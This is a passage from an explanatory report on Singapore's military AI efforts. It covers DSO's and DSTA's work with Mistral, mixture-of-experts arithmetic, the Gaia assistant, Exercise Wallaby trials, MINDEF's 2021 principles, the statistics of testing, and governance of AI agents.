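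A model on MINDEF's premises also stays the same until MINDEF changes it. That makes testing easier, but the model soon falls behind newer ones. Mistral (2025) released its flagship Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and deprecated it in favour of Large 4 on 31 October 2026.

### Fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows. In training, software compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or loss:

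loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Suppose an operations order contains the words "cross the line of departure", and a general model gives "departure" a probability of only 5% after "cross the line of". The loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. Further training on similar orders might raise the probability to 60%, which would reduce the loss to about 0.5. Fine-tuning repeats this adjustment over many examples, starting from a model that can already read and write.

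This works well for vocabulary, document formats and local usage, but poorly for facts that change every day, such as which vehicles are under repair. For those, a program can search a database and give the model the results along with the question. The partners' emphasis on retrieving information suggests that they planned something similar.

Fine-tuning on secret documents also creates a security problem, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. MINDEF would have to protect such a model as carefully as it protects the documents and restrict who could query it.

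### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large language models consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward blocks side by side in each layer, the "experts", and a small router that chooses among them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the formula for the output y, where h is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point:

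y = Σ gᵢ(h) × Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores sᵢ(h)

Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is its weight in the sum. To find the weights, the router raises e to the power of each chosen expert's score and divides each result by the sum of these values, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router chooses two for each token. If the experts' scores for one token are 1, 3, 0 and 2, the router chooses the second and fourth. Their weights are e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73 and e² / (e³ + e²) = 0.27. If the second expert's output is 10 and the fourth's is 20, the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7. The other two experts aren't used for this token, though the router may choose them for the next one. In a real model, each output is a long list of numbers.

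The word "expert" is a little misleading, because the choice of expert in Mistral's early model Mixtral 8x7B often depended more on syntax than on subject, according to *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026). A military model of this kind would probably not have separate experts on artillery and logistics.

The design is attractive because it reduces computation. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), it has 47 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 13 billion for any one token. It still matched or beat Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on all the benchmarks its developers tried. If S is the number of parameters that every token uses and E is the number in one expert across all the layers, both in billions, then S + 8E = 47 and S + 2E = 13. Each expert therefore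 has about 5.7 billion parameters, and the shared part has about 1.7 billion.

All 47 billion parameters still have to stay loaded in memory because the router may use any expert at any moment, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. This matters a good deal to a customer that has to buy its own machines. The table assumes two bytes per parameter, a common format, and leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running.

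| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 94 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5% | 238 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% | 1,350 GB |

Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts and uses four per token, so the newer designs are much more selective than Mixtral. The current flagship, Large 4, is also a mixture-of-experts model. Ang reports that it came out in October 2026 and has 1 trillion parameters. On the same assumption, it needs about 2,000 GB of memory, some 21 times as much as Mixtral. A customer can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

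### What DSO and Mistral built

On 24 April 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Mistral (2026) still described the project as joint development and gave no results. Mistral's undated case study, *Building sovereign defense AI*, reports that DSO and Mistral have built a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, partly with language data that they obtained through AI Singapore. This is very probably the model they announced in 2025, because the design matches, AI Singapore had a part in both, and DSO's Chieu Hai Leong spoke for both.

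DSO had trained its own language models for years, but it had no practical experience of training a mixture-of-experts model at large scale. Chieu said that in this field "what gets published often lags behind what actually works in practice". The two teams therefore worked in a shared development environment, where DSO could learn methods that Mistral had not published. DSO's larger aim was to be able to train models from scratch and run them without depending on any outside supplier. Hiring a supplier is a sensible way to get there if DSO keeps the skills afterwards. But the teams used Mistral's own training software, so DSO may still need Mistral, or a replacement for its tools, to train its next model.

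According to Mistral, the model's performance on tests in Southeast Asian languages was among the best "in its class" and good enough for DSO's operational uses. Mistral has an interest in reporting success, and it does not disclose the tests, scores or competing models. The model's design, including its size and number of experts, is also unpublished.

Southeast Asian languages are difficult for this type of model. Much less text exists in Malay or Tamil than in English, so developers may have to train a model on the same text several times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated data more than other models do, which means they tend to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. DSO and Mistral have not explained how they dealt with this.

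DSO and DSTA have both since extended their work with Mistral. DSO and Mistral are developing small reasoning models that can run on board autonomous systems in the field, where a model the size of Large 4 would be too big to use. DSTA made its own agreements with Mistral on 18 June 2026, according to DSTA's *News Releases*. They cover AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, and ways to evaluate, monitor and govern such agents. FCC Singapore's *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents* adds that the partners will also explore models that combine vision and language to steer drones. A drone might then follow an instruction like "go along the river to the second bridge". Since DSO and DSTA are both working with Mistral on AI for unmanned machines, they will presumably want to share what they learn.

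Mistral has made Singapore its Asia-Pacific headquarters and plans to double its staff in the region to 200 by 2027. Ang quotes Soon as saying that engineers and scientists make up over 70% of the Singapore team. This should make it easier for DSTA and DSO to get help in person, which is useful when the model is on a network that can't be accessed from Paris.

### Where DIS comes in

DIS probably had no formal role in the Mistral project, though its intelligence analysts and planners are obvious candidates to use the results. The service was not among the parties in March 2025, and it does not appear in Mistral's later accounts or in the June 2026 agreements. DSTA does name DIS when the service is a partner. A month after those agreements, for example, DSTA announced that "DIS and DSTA" would explore quantum computing with IBM.

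The clearest link is a meeting that DOTC (2025) reported on 13 June. It had hosted Arthur Mensch, a founder of Mistral, for a talk and discussion, together with the head of DIS's plans department. Staff from the SAF AI Centre and the SAF Computer Vision Unit asked about Mistral's methods, and Mensch spoke about responsible development and about cooperation between government, universities and industry. The meeting is weak evidence that DIS's engineers worked on the models.

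### DSTA and Thales

In the same months, DSTA took on AI partners for the Air Force and the SAF as a whole. At the March 2025 summit, it joined the Air Force and the American company Anduril in a project on flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together. It also showed drone-detection software it had developed with the French defence company Thales. DSTA and Thales then set up a joint laboratory, which ASDNews' *DSTA and Thales Announce AI-Driven Co-Lab to Strengthen Singapore's Defence Systems* dates to 2 April 2025.

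The software reduces false alarms from radar. A small drone can look much like a bird on radar, and birds are far more common. If a radar tracks 1,000 birds for every drone and misclassifies 1% of them as drones, its operator gets ten false alarms for each real alarm and may start to ignore them. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would leave one false alarm for each drone.

Engineers from DSTA and Thales wrote the software in five months under a 2022 cooperation agreement. DSTA contributed knowledge of drones, and Thales contributed AI skills. Thales said the results could go into systems the SAF already uses, but it did not publish how much false alarms had fallen.

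## Late 2025 to 2026: AI tools in offices and exercises, and the rules for them

DSTA began developing Gaia, a language-model tool for defence staff, in 2023, well before the agreement with Mistral. It presented the tool to journalists on 16 September 2025. Around the same time, engineers from DSTA and the DOTC took other software to the SAF's largest overseas exercise. MINDEF had by then had principles for military AI for four years, but it has published much less about how they are applied to particular tools.

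### Gaia

Journalist Ng Wei Kai (2025) reports in *New Gen AI tool accelerates workflows across Mindef, SAF* that staff across MINDEF and the SAF can use Gaia, short for Generative AI Assistant, to find information and produce reports and analysis, for instance when they need to answer a policy question quickly. DSTA built it to speed up both operational and administrative work. An official might ask it what the ministry has said about reservist pay over the past five years, then check the draft answer against the original documents.

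DSTA can switch Gaia between language models and choose the best one for each use, according to a DSTA statement carried in Malay Mail's *Singapore's DSTA unveils Gaia, a generative AI tool to revolutionise defence capabilities* (2025). Engineers usually make this possible by keeping the user's screen, document search and access controls separate from the model, which only receives and returns text. They can then replace the model without rebuilding everything else. This is useful when a flagship like Mistral Large 3 becomes outdated within a year, and it gives DSTA some protection if a foreign supplier withdraws a model. But each model makes different mistakes, so DSTA has to repeat much of its testing after a switch.

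DSTA has not named the models behind Gaia. The model DSO built with Mistral would be an obvious candidate, but neither organisation has announced a connection. DSTA said it would keep tuning Gaia with real data, which suggests that the tool was still maturing when journalists saw it. Gaia's intended users are clear, but the announcement does not include how many people in DIS or elsewhere use it, or an estimate of the time it saves. By contrast, the DOTC published how many units and agencies had joined Pinpoint, its photo and video platform.

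### Shared platforms for developers

DSTA has been more open about the platforms its developers use to build software. A team of about 85 engineers and specialists, called Cloud and Platform Engineering, runs them. The team was about a year old when GovInsider described its work in a 2026 article, *Singapore's defence tech agency bets on shared platforms to build resilient innovations*. The director responsible for these services at DSTA, Koh Jin Hou, said that the agency's use of cloud systems had grown while its developers used a scattered mix of tools and procedures. The new team brought these together and now runs the whole cloud platform.

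Getting a new product team onto the cloud platforms used to take a few weeks. It can now take as little as a day, though Koh gave no average, and a product can reach its users within three months. The platforms have taken on close to 100 product teams and supported about 1,000 developers, roughly 12 for each member of the platform team.

Koh calls the method "code low, deploy high", with low and high meaning levels of secrecy:

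1. Developers start on a commercial cloud, where they can use the most advanced AI models to write code, check its quality and look for security flaws.
2. They test the software there and confirm that its design works.
3. The code then passes through a controlled gateway into DSTA's on-premise cloud, which meets the requirements of more critical systems.

Developers can thus get help from models that DSTA could not easily install on a closed network, without moving secret data. The gateway has to be good enough to catch subtle flaws in AI-written code, which would otherwise enter the secure system. DSTA also says on its website that one of its infrastructure teams uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Oracle air-gapped cloud was still "upcoming" at the time of Koh's interview.

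Koh said the platforms serve users across MINDEF, the SAF and DSTA. He did not mention DIS or the DOTC, so any benefit to DIS's engineers is an inference. If the DOTC builds on these platforms, its small teams probably gain more than a large programme would, because a few weeks' delay matters more to a short project. They could also reuse common services from DSTA's internal catalogue, the Tech Marketplace. The DOTC is interested in the same methods, and in October 2026 it published an account of a staff visit to London to study AI-enabled software development and its uses in defence.

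### Exercise Wallaby 2025

Exercise Wallaby ran from 7 September to 2 November 2025 at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland, Australia, with over 5,000 people from the Army, the Air Force and DIS. MINDEF also lists engineers from DSTA, DSO and the Future Systems and Technology Directorate among the participants. DIS's intelligence analysts joined for the last phase, from 16 October.

The DOTC sent a team of software engineers and a designer, who sat with the analysts and changed the DOTC's software in response to their feedback. According to DOTC (2025), this was the first time SAF software engineers had deployed to Wallaby. Bryan Lian, one of the engineers, said the team released new features during the exercise.

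Shortly before, at Exercise Forging Sabre in Idaho, the DOTC had supported a system remotely. It was the DOTC's first exercise, and it supplied a version of Pinpoint to the SAF unit that makes media products for information operations. A product manager travelled with the system and reported problems to engineers in Singapore, who updated it remotely, according to DOTC (2025). This requires fewer people on site, but an engineer sitting beside an analyst can notice problems that the analyst has stopped mentioning. The DOTC did not publish how many features it released at Wallaby or how much time they saved, so its claim of greater efficiency depends on the team's own account.

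DSTA played a larger part, having developed more than 20 new applications for the exercise in robotics, AI, communications and defence against drones. In the best-documented trial, one operator controlled a group of drones, and DSTA's software combined thousands of their photographs into a 3D map. Software usually does this by finding the same point in several overlapping photographs and calculating its position from the different angles. DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025) reports that, in an hour, the system mapped an area 25 times larger than before.

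That is the only measured result from the exercise that bears on AI, and it is incomplete. DSTA reported a 25-fold increase in area but did not say how large the earlier area was or how closely the map matched the ground. An error of two metres would matter to a driver who needed to know whether a vehicle could fit between two buildings, though hardly to someone choosing a route through a valley.

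Official accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit for the drone trial. DSTA writes mainly about its own engineers and the Army troops they worked with. MINDEF says DSTA had the central role in developing and integrating the new technologies, working with DSO and the directorate. In a parliamentary reply of August 2026, Chan credited both DSTA and DSO. None of these accounts describes DSO's contribution to the mapping, which could have been anything from a core algorithm to advice.

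Wallaby therefore tested two partnerships at once, one between DSTA's engineers and the Army, and the other between the DOTC's engineers and DIS's own analysts. The two may have overlapped in the planning and live video systems that DSTA improved for use across the SAF. MINDEF does not say who built the models for DIS's demonstration of unmanned vehicles with computer vision, so they may also have overlapped there.

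The DSTA partnership continued after the exercise. DSTA's *Driving Tech Innovations at Speed* (2026) recounts that DSTA and an Army division showed the mapping drones to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong in April 2026. The control system can also run ground robots and uncrewed boats, which should reduce retraining when the SAF buys a new machine. The DOTC kept looking for users outside DIS. In November 2025, it held a two-week hackathon with people from across the SAF, and the following summer some of its staff sailed on a Navy patrol vessel to see how the crew worked.

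### The 2021 principles

MINDEF's public rules for such systems consist of four principles. Ng Eng Hen called them "preliminary" when he announced them in 2021, according to Milipol Asia-Pacific's *Military use of artificial intelligence has potential for destruction and disruption*. The fullest official text is in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, in which Singapore said it had consulted defence technologists, military planners, international law experts and policy professionals.

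| Principle | Risk it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The system behaves in ways nobody planned | Well-defined intended uses; developers and users are both responsible for outcomes |
| Reliable | Errors and inaccuracies | Testing to a level appropriate for the intended use; consistent output with little unintended bias |
| Robust | An adversary exploits the system | Design against cyberattacks and attempts to fool the model; well-documented development, so that people can explain the system |
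| Safe | Failure where lives or equipment are at stake | Safety for the platform and for the people and assets around it |

The four principles have changed little since. The minister repeated them in September 2024 (Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*) and in February 2025, at a round table on military AI that the Aspen Strategy Group and Amazon Web Services held. The later speech, Ng (2025), in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, covers the principles in one sentence and has more on organisation. It describes one of DIS's main priorities as making the best use of new technologies, especially AI, across the SAF's operations. Ng also doubted whether countries could agree on rules even for civilian AI.

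The principles are sensible but leave the hardest decisions to whoever applies them. If Gaia omits an exception when summarising a safety regulation, and an officer forwards the summary without checking it, the first principle makes both DSTA and the officer responsible but does not set out how to divide the blame. The principles also do not list any decisions that a person must always make. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*, Zaqy (2025) came closer to this when he told a conference in Seoul that "humans must still own the consequences", though this is a weaker requirement than having a person approve an action before it happens.

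Singapore has made political commitments on military AI by endorsing several international statements, including a US-led political declaration and the 2024 *Blueprint for Action* from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. In its UN submission, Singapore supports creating a UN working group on military AI and accepts that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, which legally binds the SAF whether or not it uses AI.

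### Who tests the systems

The second principle requires testing but does not specify who should do it. In practice, the organisations that build and use the systems seem to do most of it. In March 2025 GovInsider reported that DSTA was working with companies and researchers on verification and validation frameworks for autonomous systems that use AI. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need. At Wallaby, DSTA, DSO and the Future Systems and Technology Directorate evaluated new systems in the field with the SAF. DSO and the SAF AI Centre also work to make AI more robust.

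Under this arrangement, the people who test the systems understand them, but DSTA may be judging its own products. Soldiers who have to rely on a tool are a useful check because they have every reason to complain if it fails, though they would not easily find a rare fault.

Rare faults are expensive to rule out. If a system makes a serious error in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it makes none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the error rate is below p need enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

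- For an error rate below 1 in 100, they need about 300 tests without a serious error.
- For an error rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

The tests must also resemble real use, or their results mean little. What counts as "appropriate for their intended use" therefore has a large effect on the cost of testing. A few hundred questions might be enough for an office assistant whose drafts a person checks, while software that identifies vehicles from the air would need many more tests, in different weather and terrain.

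Frequent changes make this harder. The DOTC's engineers released features during an exercise, and DSTA can give Gaia a new model whenever a better one becomes available. Most such changes are probably harmless, and developers can automate many of the checks, but neither organisation has described how it decides when a change requires full retesting. The announcements of Gaia and the Wallaby trials include no error rates, and the only published measurement, the size of the drone map, concerns speed and coverage. MINDEF has good reasons to hide the weaknesses of a targeting system, but those reasons are less convincing for an office assistant.

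### Outside assessments

Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school at Nanyang Technological University, has written more than most on Singapore's military AI. His chapter "Reimagining Defense Innovation" (2024) appears in *The Very Long Game*, a collection of 25 country studies from the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, edited by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky.

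*Rethinking Singapore's Defence Innovation in a Multipolar World* (Raska, 2025) identifies a key challenge in export controls and growing techno-nationalism, where governments treat technology as a national asset to keep from others. That October, *In a world rushing for arms, Singapore must 'outsmart the queue'* (Raska, 2025) called for a rethink of how Singapore acquires and develops military technology, because suppliers are fragmented and buyers face long waits. DSTA's developers are exposed to export controls and techno-nationalism because the AI models they use on the commercial cloud mostly belong to foreign companies.

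He is also concerned with how new ideas spread. In RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), he argues that innovation in Ukraine has come much more from networks of practitioners who adapt as they fight than from orders at the top. The SAF's challenge is to make this kind of adaptation a lasting habit in all its services. The engineers at Wallaby worked in roughly the way he recommends, but a few teams at an annual exercise are only a small start for a force of the SAF's size.

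The consultant Fang (2026) argues in *AI will change warfare but people remain core to SAF* that the SAF must improve relations between people and machines. His point applies to Gaia too, because staff will save no time with the assistant if they distrust it and will let its errors into reports if they trust it too much.

These assessments cover organisation and strategy. They do not measure how well the SAF's AI works, which an outsider could hardly judge without access to the systems. RSIS is also close to the ministry's work, since it co-hosts the region's Digital Defence Symposium with a defence centre that Singapore helped to launch. This does not make Raska's criticism less sound, but it leaves Singapore without an outside body that has both the access and the independence to audit military AI.

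No official seems to have replied to Raska directly, though some statements address the same topics. In February 2026 Chan listed alternative sources of supply among the ways to make the SAF resilient. In a reply to Parliament in August, he said that innovation comes from across the force and cited an app for helicopter evacuations that a conscript-led team had developed.

### A cyber test centre, AI agents and a training command

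In the same February speech, Chan announced that DIS would turn its Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre (CyTEC) into a Cyber Defence Test and Experimentation Centre, keeping the abbreviation. The centre trains cyber defenders and will also get new technology for experiments. Although the name includes "Test", Chan gave the centre no role in testing AI systems for the SAF. It could still become a good place to study AI agents that defend networks, because engineers can attack a practice network without endangering a real one.

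Such agents were a main subject of *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (Leong, 2026), delivered at the Digital Defence Symposium on 20 July. Leong said AI agents already hunt for malicious software and read millions of log entries on their own. Attackers have similar tools, so defenders without them will be badly exposed. He also said technology was becoming "an actor in its own right", whereas Zaqy had told his audience in Seoul less than a year earlier that "technology is a tool".

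He said, "Machines cannot carry responsibility — people and institutions must." He added that senior officials and commanders could not leave this to their IT teams, particularly where agents have access to sensitive data or can carry out lethal tasks. However, he announced no new rules for agents, and the 2021 principles fit them less well than they fit a tool like Gaia. For example, an agent that protects a network might be allowed to disconnect any computer that seems infected. Its intended use is well defined, but it could mistake a software update for an attack and cut off a command post during an operation. Besides defining its use, its developers would have to specify which computers it must never disconnect and when it must ask a person.

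More than 300 people from 35 countries attended the symposium, according to MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026). At the next symposium, DIS will help run the first regional cyber exercise for Southeast Asian militaries, in which their teams will practise defending networks together.

On 6 November 2026, DIS inaugurated its training command, about three years later than planned. DIS already had training in place before then. The new commander, Steven Lim, had headed the service's training department, and two of the command's schools came from the SAF's existing military intelligence institute, according to *国防数码防卫与情报军新设训练指挥部 教军人用AI提取情报* (2026), a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper.

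The most important part for AI is the new Intelligence Technology and Analysis School, which is due to open in April 2027. It will teach soldiers to work with cloud systems, large data sets, AI models and automation. A wing for intelligence from public sources will open the same month. If the courses are good, analysts will be better at spotting a model's mistakes and telling engineers what they need. AsiaOne's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026) reports that reservists will also get structured training. Another of the command's schools will work with universities and companies to keep DIS staff up to date. AsiaOne's account does not mention a teaching role for DSTA or DSO.
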